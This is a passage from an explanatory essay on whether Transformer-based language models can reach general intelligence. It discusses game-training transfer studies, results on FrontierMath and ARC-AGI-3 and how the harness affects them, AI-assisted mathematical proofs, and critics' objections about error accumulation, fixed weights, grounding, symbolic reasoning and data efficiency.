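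A comparison model trained on mathematics scored 50.1% on the same mathematics tests. It did far worse on geometry, averaging 28.4% across the two tests, but it scored only 3.8% on one of them, which is so low that it may reflect a problem with the format of the answers. The geometry comparison is therefore weak evidence that games are better training than mathematics.

The researchers then varied the Snake training.

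| Training on Snake | Visual mathematics | Block scenes | Geometry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.7% | 54.9% | 44.8% |
| Full method | 49.4% | 82.6% | 55.0% |
| Random moves marked as correct | 47.5% | 55.4% | 47.5% |
| Imitating correct moves | 38.0% | 71.5% | 32.1% |
| No reasoning hints in the prompt | 48.0% | 80.4% | 50.1% |

Marking random moves as correct removed almost all the benefit, so the model must have learned something from the game itself. Training the model to imitate correct moves made it worse at mathematics and geometry, which suggests that transfer depends on the training method as well as the game.

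The game prompts normally included hints from GPT-4o, such as to calculate the distance to each apple. Without these hints (last row), the gain in visual mathematics shrank from 1.7 points to 0.3. Gains remained much larger on the block scenes, which test counting and simple arithmetic with pictures of 3D objects. Snake probably improved the model's handling of space and position, but its effect on mathematics seems to have come mostly from the mathematical hints.

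### A fairer comparison

In *GlyphBench* (September 2026), Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues reported a test with better controls. They trained three copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, using the same basic method. One copy was trained on 100 game tasks that displayed the board as a grid of symbols, another on 100 mathematics problems, and the third on 100 programming problems. All three then answered the same 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection that includes algebra, puzzles and questions about networks of points.

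| Training | Reasoning Gym |
| --- | --- |
| None | 56.0% |
| Programming | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

Mathematics training produced almost as much gain, so most of the gain wasn't unique to games. The comparison also favoured games in one respect, because the game tasks could generate new situations throughout training, while the mathematics and programming copies trained repeatedly on the same 100 problems.

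Game training had no clear effect on other tests. The score on recent mathematics competitions went from 78.6% to 78.4%. The score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software, fell from 9.6% to 7.2%, a drop that could be due to chance. These results come from only one training run of each kind, so a repeat might also change game training's small lead over mathematics training on Reasoning Gym.

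Together, the studies make some transfer from games plausible, but it seems to be uneven and to depend on what the model already knows. Transfer is also uncertain outside games. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of models trained on mathematics and programming, describes the extent of transfer from reinforcement learning as "actively debated".

All these language models had been trained on a great deal of text before they played any games, so the game training could draw out knowledge they already had. DeepMind's chess network has no such background. It accepts only chess positions and moves, so it can't take an algebra problem as input.

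None of these experiments tested whether learning chess helps with anything else. Researchers could train one copy of a language model on chess and another on an equal amount of non-chess material, then compare them on tasks unrelated to either. If the chess copy did better on many such tasks, that would be evidence for premise 3 that playing strength can't provide.

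## How general are the strongest current systems, and how much is the Transformer's doing?

By the end of 2026, the strongest language models had produced results in research mathematics, unfamiliar games, computer use and professional work. These results span a much wider range of tasks than chess, but they come from whole systems, each made up of a network, its training and a harness. To determine how much the Transformer contributes, researchers need comparisons that change only one of these parts, and developers seldom publish them.

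### Mathematics, from set problems to open ones

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2025, solved 13% of them. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 98% on a revised version of the set, which leaves almost no room to measure further improvement.

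OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 original problems, along with their solutions. But this access doesn't seem to explain the scores. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those Epoch AI withheld. If a similar share of the revised set is still hidden, a model also can't reach 98% overall without solving nearly all the hidden problems.

In the GPT-5 Pro comparison, Epoch AI let the models search the web and run code, so when a problem needs a long calculation, the network may only have to write a suitable program. Chance also affects which problems the model solves. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro again in its own setup, the model again solved six problems, but not all the same ones, for a total of eight across the two runs.

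Open problems are a harder test because they have no known answers that could have leaked into the training data. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unnamed, unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, in 372 groups. If each group answers one problem, about nine in ten problems produced no result that OpenAI considered significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

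Some of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI acknowledges that it verified some results less thoroughly than others, and the panel of mathematicians it consulted has not endorsed them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error that also affected the other two. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company revised 14 more. These 17 are 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but nobody could have read them all that quickly, so the true share with errors is probably higher.

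Mint also reports OpenAI's account of an earlier proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. The model reportedly took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to write and check a formal version. If so, the system can keep working on a single problem for days.

The best-verified result came from Anthropic. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician there, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the negative even integers. The function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean.

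Nobody could check the proof by reading it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from basic axioms. Volunteers finished checking the proof in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and that two tools confirmed it proves the Riemann hypothesis rather than a similar-looking statement. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof.

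The proof also settles one of OpenAI's October claims, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. If the relevant zeros all have real part 1/2, that claim is true, although OpenAI's argument for it could still contain a mistake.

International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports Alpöge as saying that he steered the project towards a promising approach and that Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge works for Anthropic, so he has some reason to praise Claude, but he was also giving away credit he could have claimed for himself.

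Claude had no known proof of the Riemann hypothesis to recall, so the proof is a very strong counterexample to the view that language models only repeat their training data. It is weaker evidence about a Transformer alone, because the Lean check certifies the proof but doesn't show how Alpöge and Claude found it. If Claude could test its steps in Lean while working, the checker would have caught mistakes that the network missed, which would count as help from a harness.

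In all these cases, people also chose the question. Open-ended research includes deciding what to ask and building theories that others can use, and there is less evidence that current systems can do either. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, mentions an OpenAI mathematics paper that may be an example of theory-building by AI, but a dispute about which earlier work the paper should have cited puts that in doubt.

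### The same network in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games without instructions, gives a rare chance to separate a model's contribution from its harness's. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort in each. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

The Standard harness, ARC Prize's minimal one, lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses old material.

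| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

All twelve runs used the same weights and architecture, so a limit of the architecture can't explain why Astra scored only 62.7% in the Standard harness. The same network could play nearly all the games efficiently once it kept its earlier reasoning.

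The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises that Astra scored higher in the Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. But the title goes too far, because the Adapter adds no knowledge of the games. It mostly gives Astra back its own earlier work, which is what a chain of thought is supposed to do, while the Standard harness discards part of that work. So the Adapter score of 99.9% is closer to what Astra can do with its chain of thought intact, and the Standard score of 62.7% is what it can do when it has to start each move from its notes.

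The people who tried the games could remember what they had just been thinking, so the Adapter is the fairer comparison with them in this respect. Astra also used 49% fewer tokens with the Adapter on the runs it solved in both harnesses. OpenAI had noticed something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to work out each game again on every turn when it lost its earlier reasoning.

There is still a good case for the Standard harness. It gives every developer's model the same interface, and ARC Prize expects a future AGI to manage with it. A capable person who could keep only their notes would presumably learn to write good ones. Astra did this to some extent, inventing a shorthand for objects, coordinates and unfinished plans. But OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness is unfamiliar to Astra, which lost 36 points under it at maximum effort. This loss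 shows a weakness in generality, even if it has little to do with the architecture.

In the table, Astra did worse in the Standard harness with low effort than with none, possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible notes, which survive from move to move. If so, Astra was still reasoning at the "none" setting. Either way, it could write text and read it back, so it wasn't limited to a single pass, and these scores don't test the strictest reading of "alone".

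Comparisons between models also have to use the same harness. The Next Web points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Changing the model still added about 55 points, but Astra may differ from Sol in design, size, data and reinforcement learning, so we can't tell which change was responsible.

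The scores measure efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished. With the Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is stricter than an average person's performance because it leaves out people who gave up. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%, so even Astra's 62.7% may be above average.

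The action count measures how quickly Astra, once trained, works out a new game, and Astra does this very well. Chollet's definition of intelligence would also take into account how much practice on other material Astra needed first, which the count leaves out.

### What is known about these networks?

The leading developers disclose little about their systems' architectures, so it is hard to tell how much credit the Transformer deserves. OpenAI describes Astra as the product of "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which would fit almost any network design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes less than two pages to its section on data and training, and more than 25 to its section on how well people can monitor the model.

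Outsiders know even less about the other systems. OpenAI hasn't named the model behind the October manuscripts, and Alpöge worked with a version of Claude that Anthropic used internally. All of these are probably Transformers, perhaps with modifications, but this is an assumption.

Developers who release a model's weights also have to reveal its architecture, because nobody can run the weights without it. Many of these open models are Transformers in which a layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one, and each token passes through only a few of them. This reduces the computation needed to run a very large network, but the layer still combines attention with a feed-forward step. The closed models may be built in a similar way.

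Open models also let researchers isolate parts of a system. Creus Castanyer and colleagues did this for further reinforcement learning, and He and colleagues did it for written reasoning by replacing it with filler. The gains they measured can't be added up to give the Transformer's share, because how much one part contributes depends on the others. With Astra, for example, going from no reasoning effort to the maximum added 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only 1.9 in the Adapter.

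It probably isn't useful to ask what percentage of the credit the Transformer deserves. If these systems are Transformers, their successes show that the architecture didn't prevent them. For each task a system has mastered, suitable weights exist, and developers found them with data and computing power they could obtain. This meets the strongest of the three senses of "can deliver", but only for those tasks and with the help each system had. The successes don't show that the Transformer was necessary, since another design with the same training and harness might have done as well.

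### Strengths and weaknesses of the same model

The best models perform unevenly across tasks, and their weak spots aren't always where people would expect. The table compares tasks that the same model did well on with tasks it did less well on.

| Model | Did well | Did less well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 with the Adapter: 99.9% | Operating a computer, OSWorld 2.0: 72.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Security test ExploitBench: 100% | Security test ExploitGym: 42.4% |
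| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierMath Tier 4: 98% | Chess: about the level of a good club player |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Solving an open problem in mathematics, according to OpenAI | Public ARC-AGI-3 games with OpenAI's harness: 38.3% |

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can carry out tasks on a computer by using its programs as a person would. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for Astra, which took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Astra had nearly perfect scores on research-level mathematics, but it still failed more than a quarter of these tasks and improved on GPT-5.6 Sol by only seven points. OpenAI also reports that tasks ran 1.9 times as fast on a different test of computer use, but it had updated the harness at the same time, so the speedup can't all be attributed to Astra.

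The programmer Simon Willison lists the two security results, which are a reason to be wary of perfect scores. One test alone would have suggested either that Astra had mastered the field or that it failed more than half the time.

Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 shows how a harness can exaggerate how uneven a model's abilities are. Sol could do original mathematics, but with the official harness it scored about 35 points below the average human tester's estimated 48% on the public games. With OpenAI's harness, the gap was about 10 points.

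Leading models can also fail at tasks that require ordinary specialist knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 topped a widely cited index of model intelligence in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In the same month, Partly (2026), a company that sells AI for car repair, reported that Fable could name the exact variant of only four cars in 20 from their identification numbers. Human experts got 18 of 250 wrong on their first attempt. Partly was promoting its own model, which was trained on licensed manufacturers' data and identified 19 cars in 20. The general models had only the open web, so they may have failed more from lack of information than from lack of ability.

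Models can be uneven from one attempt to the next as well. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives its result on a test of analysing real spreadsheets and reports. It answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, with a chance p of a right answer each time, then

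$$p^5=0.625,\quad\text{so}\quad p\approx 0.91$$

If every question were equally hard, a model that is right 91% of the time would answer a question correctly five times in a row about 62.5% of the time. It would fail more than a third of the time. Some questions are harder than others, so a model with that five-in-a-row rate must have an average accuracy below 91%. In the extreme case, where it always got the same 62.5% of the questions right and the rest wrong, its average would be 62.5%.

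Newer models aren't better at everything. thezvi found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. That is one user's impression, but such a difference could easily not show up in benchmark scores.

Developers also still build separate models for particular fields. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Both results are impressive, but they come from separate specialist models, so combining them with the achievements of Astra or Claude would not show that any one system is general.

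### Has general intelligence arrived?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said that "arc-agi-3 is now saturated". According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the press reported his position as an announcement that AI was now broadly as capable as people, though the quoted comment is a much weaker claim. ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. It also notes that the test's games have predictable rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

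OpenAI's Charter instead requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. The news site EconoTimes (2026) observes that OpenAI published no score for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, so the announcement didn't show whether Astra meets this standard. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than Astra on a follow-up test, but that doesn't show that either model outperforms people. The Charter also requires a system to be highly autonomous. A system that fails a quarter of its computer tasks, or answers differently from one attempt to the next, will often need someone to check its work.

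Astra's action counts are good evidence of the efficiency that ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires, but only on one kind of game. The definition covers every skill that people can acquire, so success at more games of the same kind would add little evidence that Astra meets it. Chollet's original measure is even harder to apply, because it depends on a system's previous experience, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about Astra's training for anyone to quantify it.

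Hendrycks and colleagues published two totals. The higher, 57%, is for GPT-5, which is older than Astra. Astra would presumably do better on mathematics and reasoning. But GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, which is worth 10% of the total, and the Provider Adapter would not change that, because it preserves reasoning during a game but does not change the weights. Unless Astra can also retain what it learns after the game ends, it can't score more than 90%.

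## Why do critics think the architecture is insufficient?

Several well-known AI researchers don't expect today's language models to become generally intelligent, however large they get. They include Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks; Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist. François Chollet has raised related objections, as has Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI. Most of these critics talk about "large language models" rather than Transformers, so an objection that seems to be about the architecture may be about the training method, the data or the lack of a body.

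### Errors that build up

In a debate at New York University in 2023, LeCun argued that language models that write one token at a time are doomed because their errors accumulate. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good. The probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

The same calculation applies to steps of reasoning. If each step has a 1% chance of error, the chance of getting 500 steps in a row right is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

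| Error rate per step | Chance that 500 steps are all right | Steps until the chance falls to half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 61% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 6,931 |

The formula holds only if errors are independent and nothing corrects them. Even then, it doesn't set a fixed limit, because a model that makes a tenth as many errors per step can take about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success.

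A model with a chain of thought can read back a mistake and fix it. Suppose it catches a share c of its errors, but also spoils a share f of its correct steps by "correcting" them. Its error rate becomes

$$e'=e(1-c)+(1-e)f$$

Suppose a model gets 1% of its steps wrong. If it corrects 90% of those errors without changing any correct steps, its error rate falls to 0.1%, and its chance of completing 500 steps without an error rises from 0.7% to 61%. If it also turns 1% of its correct steps into errors, its error rate is 1.09% and that chance is 0.4%, which is lower than if it hadn't checked its work.

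Early models were bad at checking their own reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5%. Reinforcement learning seems to have helped since then. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had rewarded a model for correct final answers without showing it how to reason. The model started going back over its earlier steps, and its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Better checking probably explains only part of that gain.

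Errors aren't independent either, so models can do worse than the formula predicts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gave models a plan and all the facts they needed, leaving them only a long series of simple steps to carry out. The models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models did too, but models trained to reason before answering did not.

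In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues had a language model solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their software gave the model the strategy and the current state, asked for one move, and repeated the question until one answer was three votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability p and k is the required lead, the chance of choosing a wrong move is at most

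$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k}$$

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, that is about one in a million. Voting works only if the mistakes vary between attempts, and this task was unusually easy to split into small pieces. Still, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong within 50 moves on 12 discs when it had to write out the whole solution by itself.

LeCun's formula therefore describes a model that writes without checking, and it would apply equally to a recurrent network that did the same. It is an objection to that way of generating answers and to training that doesn't teach correction. The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much correction can achieve. Without it, Alpöge and Claude would have needed an error rate of about one in 25 million lines to have even a 50% chance of getting every line right. They didn't need to be that accurate because Lean rejects invalid steps. Most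 work has no such checker, so a model has to notice its own mistakes.

### Weights that never change

A language model's weights normally stay fixed once people start using it. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says it is strange to expect PhD-level expertise from something that no longer learns. He and his former student Khurram Javed base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, so a mind can only approximate it. Each mind also encounters its own small part of the world, so it has to keep adjusting its approximation to fit that part. Training in advance can't replace this, because nobody knows beforehand which part a mind will encounter.

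Defenders of the architecture can reply that models learn during use by reading their context. GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games this way, and it could keep notes. Javed accepts that context changes what a model does, but he doesn't think it is enough. He gives the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of how one's body is positioned. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can relearn how by watching their feet. A note saying that the sense has gone would not teach them to walk. Notes work well for facts and explicit rules, but it is much less clear that they can replace a skill that takes years of practice.

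Developers can also train a model further after releasing it. Javed himself mentions Tab and Composer, two products from the programming company Cursor whose weights do change. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from many users and updates the model with a large batch. That works for knowledge everyone shares, but one user can't teach their own copy something specific.

Updating on one example at a time risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning damages old knowledge. Suppose a tiny network multiplies two input numbers by two weights and adds the results. Its weights start at (1, 0), so the input (1, 0) correctly gives 1. The network now has to learn that the input (1, 1) should give 3 instead of 1. Training by gradient descent on this example alone raises both weights equally, to (2, 1), which corrects the new answer but makes the input (1, 0) give 2.

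| Method | New weights | Answer to (1, 1), should be 3 | Answer to (1, 0), should be 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change both weights equally | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| Change only the second weight | (1, 2) | 3 | 1 |

Both methods learn the new example, but only changing the second weight preserves the old one. Sutton wants networks to learn a separate step size for every weight, so that most weights hardly move when a new example arrives. He calls forgetting "totally curable" with the right algorithm.

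He also wants networks to keep producing new units, because ordinary training uses up the variety that came from their random starting weights. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024). They trained networks on a long series of tasks that each involved telling two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from as high as 89% on early tasks to 77% by the 2,000th, about what a network with no hidden layers achieves. Their remedy, continual backprop, kept the networks able to learn by regularly replacing a few little-used units with new random ones. The networks were not Transformers, so the problem isn't specific to that architecture.

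Language models have had mixed results in tests of whether they can learn new material without forgetting old material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write its own study notes, train on them and then answer questions without the passage. The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone, and 47.0% after training on notes it had learned to write well. But as it studied more passages, it forgot earlier ones. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on example answers, even when both teach the new task equally well.

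Javed told the podcast's hosts that his algorithms could "absolutely" work for large language models, but he thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch, because the network has to learn its step sizes along with everything else. He also told Sequoia Capital that the gap is "absolutely an algorithmic gap". He is objecting to the learning algorithm rather than to the Transformer. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to develop such algorithms, so they have a commercial interest in the claim that current methods fall short. They haven't yet shown that their algorithms work at the scale of a leading language model.

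Goertzel makes a broader objection in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023). He attributes many weaknesses of language models to their design, which he contrasts with the several interacting systems in a human mind. He argues that incremental improvements to these models won't produce human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing power. His objection concerns architecture in the sense of the whole system's design. He allows that language models could be important parts of an AGI, so he more clearly opposes relying on a Transformer alone than using one at all. His examples are mid-2023 models, which predate models trained to reason at length.

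### Learning about the world from text

LeCun's other main objection is that text contains too little about the physical world. He often compares a language model with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second, the child has received

$$16{,}000\times 3{,}600\times 2\ \text{MB}\approx 1.2\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

through the eyes. That is roughly as much as the whole training text of a large language model, which would take one person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that learning from text alone will never be enough.

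The calculation is less decisive than it looks because much of what reaches the eyes is redundant. A wall looks almost the same from one second to the next, and text often carries more information per byte. People who are blind from birth also develop ordinary general intelligence, so vision can't be essential, although they do have touch, hearing and a body that moves. LeCun's stronger argument is that some knowledge, such as how a wet glass slips in the hand, is seldom written down.

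This objection concerns training on text, but developers already train Transformers on images, video and robot movements as well. In *RT-2* (2023), Brohan, Brown and colleagues at Google DeepMind represented a robot arm's movements as tokens and trained one network on them along with pictures and text from the web. The robot succeeded 62% of the time in situations missing from the robot data, compared with 32% for an earlier model without the web training. Some knowledge from pictures and text therefore carried over to physical actions, but the robot still failed more than a third of the time, so its understanding of its surroundings was limited.

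Training on video doesn't guarantee that a network learns physics either. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) trained video generators on simulated balls that moved and collided. The generators predicted accurately within the range of speeds and sizes they had seen but failed outside it, where they tended to imitate the most similar training example. They also gave more weight to a ball's colour than to its speed. The Transformer that continued planetary orbits without learning Newton's law had a similar weakness, though it did better after other researchers changed its inputs and training.

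LeCun thinks that predicting every detail of a video is the wrong training objective, because many details are unpredictable and don't matter. He wants networks to predict an abstract description of what comes next. This isn't an argument against Transformers. V-JEPA 2 (2025), a system his colleagues based on this idea when he was at Meta, is built out of Transformer layers.

Sutton has a different objection, which more recorded or simulated data wouldn't resolve. He doubts that any simulation could capture the wear in a robot's motors, let alone other people's minds. One of the hosts objected that several self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulators. Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators whenever they failed to match the real world, and he would like the machine to make those corrections itself. On this view, a model needs to act and see what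 happens. A body is one way to do that, but Sutton doesn't consider it essential, because he says a learning agent could also live entirely on the internet.

Łukasz Kaiser, one of the Transformer's inventors, agrees with the critics that a lot is missing here. In *Learning Powerful Models* (2025), a talk he gave while working at OpenAI, he asked whether ChatGPT could go to a bar and hold a conversation. It would have to take in a physical setting, keep track of several people and tell a joke that suited them. He called reasoning about such things "the final frontier". He said this was because developers could train reasoning only where someone can check the answer, and nobody can mark a joke right or wrong.

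### Reasoning with explicit symbols

Marcus argues that reliable reasoning needs explicit symbols and rules that apply to any value of a variable. In his best-known example, from the 1990s, a network learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on even ones, which end in 0. A person who has seen 1010 → 1010 and 0110 → 0110 will answer 1111 with 1111. The network tends to answer 1110, because the last digit was always 0 in training. It has learned to predict each digit separately instead of learning the rule that the output equals the input.

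This objection is about the architecture itself, but Marcus used a simple network with separate weights for each digit. A Transformer uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns about copying a 1 elsewhere can also help with the last digit. That removes one cause of the failure, but it doesn't prevent every failure of this kind. Language models that subtracted the five small kiwis also applied a habit where they needed a rule. Marcus welcomed the Tower of Hanoi results of Shojaee and colleagues as support for his view.

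One reply is that models can write and run programs. ARC Prize let Astra do this in one of its tests. Besides the maze solver, Astra wrote programs for combat and for the routes of moving guards, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. A program follows its rules exactly, however unusual the numbers, so the network only has to write a correct program.

Marcus regards this as a concession. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he argues that a neural network that relies on a code interpreter is the kind of hybrid he has recommended for decades. He has a point, since a system that hands its exact reasoning to an interpreter isn't a Transformer alone, except on the harness reading. But this doesn't show that people must build symbols into the network's design, as some critics claim. Astra had no built-in maze solver, but wrote one after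 learning to program from examples.

Astra also used symbols without an interpreter, in the shorthand it invented for its notes. ARC Prize gives an example from one game, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which is a plan for changing the lengths of coloured mechanisms in order. Astra then had to follow the plan by itself. Its near-perfect score with the Provider Adapter suggests that a network can apply explicit rules quite reliably while working only in text, at least in games with fixed rules. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that reliable reasoning needs a separate symbolic component, though it is still wise to let the model run code when a long calculation needs an exact answer.

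Some sceptics have blamed the training instead. Sequoia Capital's *The New Ideas Needed for AGI*, from the time of GPT-4o, reports that Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, thought a Transformer could represent very deep chains of deduction with perfect accuracy but that the right learning algorithm was missing. His view fits the theorems on chains of thought, which show that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them. OpenAI's o3, a language model that reasons in text, solved about three quarters of ARC's early puzzles in December 2024, although Sequoia Capital had suggested that solving them would take a different kind of token because language couldn't express the knowledge they required.

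### How much data a person needs

People seem to learn from far less data than language models do. A 13-year-old has heard or read at most about 100 million words, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on a similar amount. Meta trained its Llama 3 models (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as much. But if LeCun's estimate of what reaches a child's eyes is about right, a four-year-old has received at least as many bytes as Llama 3. Whether people learn from less data overall therefore depends on how much of that visual information counts.

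People also start with what evolution gave them. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes, which is far too little to hold a large language model's weights. It could still hold a very good learning procedure, which the critics think machines lack.

Part of the data gap comes from how developers train Transformers, as the first BabyLM competition showed in 2023. Developers had trillions of words available and used them, but the competition's winning models were Transformers that learned from no more than 100 million words, and they beat models trained on trillions of words on the competition's tests. Those tests mostly covered grammar and basic understanding, so the result doesn't show that a Transformer could learn mathematics or medicine from a child's share of text.

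Kaiser considers "can machines learn from less data" the most useful question to ask about progress in AI. He gives the example of San Francisco's self-driving cars, which had driven in the city far more than most people ever will but couldn't take him across the bridge to Berkeley, a trip that any driver with that much experience could make. He also cites scientific research, where a mathematician may have only three or four papers about the object she is studying.

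Making Transformers bigger doesn't help much, in his account, because the training data a network needs grows in proportion, or nearly in proportion, to its number of layers. Before OpenAI had reasoning models, its researchers extrapolated how larger models would score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their models scored about 35%, and reaching 60% seemed to require hundreds of trillions of weights, too many to train with all the text on the internet.

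Chains of thought changed this. GPT-4-class models solved about 13% of the problems on the AIME competition, while o1-preview solved 56% and o1 solved 83%. OpenAI trained these reasoning models on relatively few mathematics and programming problems compared with the amount of text earlier models had learned from. But they started from a network already trained on most of the internet, so the comparison shows how efficiently a trained model can learn more, not how much data it needs in total. In Kaiser's other example, a model without tools has to memorise the opening times of every zoo in the world, whereas one that can search the web needs to learn only one method, from a few examples.

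Kyunghyun Cho, a co-inventor of the attention mechanism, disagrees with the critics about data. According to SuperDataScience's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho*, he believes large Transformers already extract most of the patterns in any passively collected dataset. He would rather have models choose what data to collect next, so that rare and informative examples come up more often. If he is right, human learning looks efficient partly because people choose what to look at and try, and the remedy would be better data rather than a new architecture.

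### Chollet's changing assessment

Chollet's definition of intelligence is the most precise version of the data argument. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. At the time, leading models without reasoning scored 0% on his second set of puzzles, and o3 scored 1–2%.

Articles still quote Chollet's 2024 remark that large language models are a dead end on the way to AGI. His view had begun to change by the end of that year, when o3 did well on the first set of puzzles and he acknowledged that it could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models couldn't. Chollet (2025) makes a narrower criticism in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, a summary of a conference talk: "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization." Pretraining is the first stage of training, in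 which a model learns to predict text, so more reinforcement learning could get a model past this plateau without a change of architecture.

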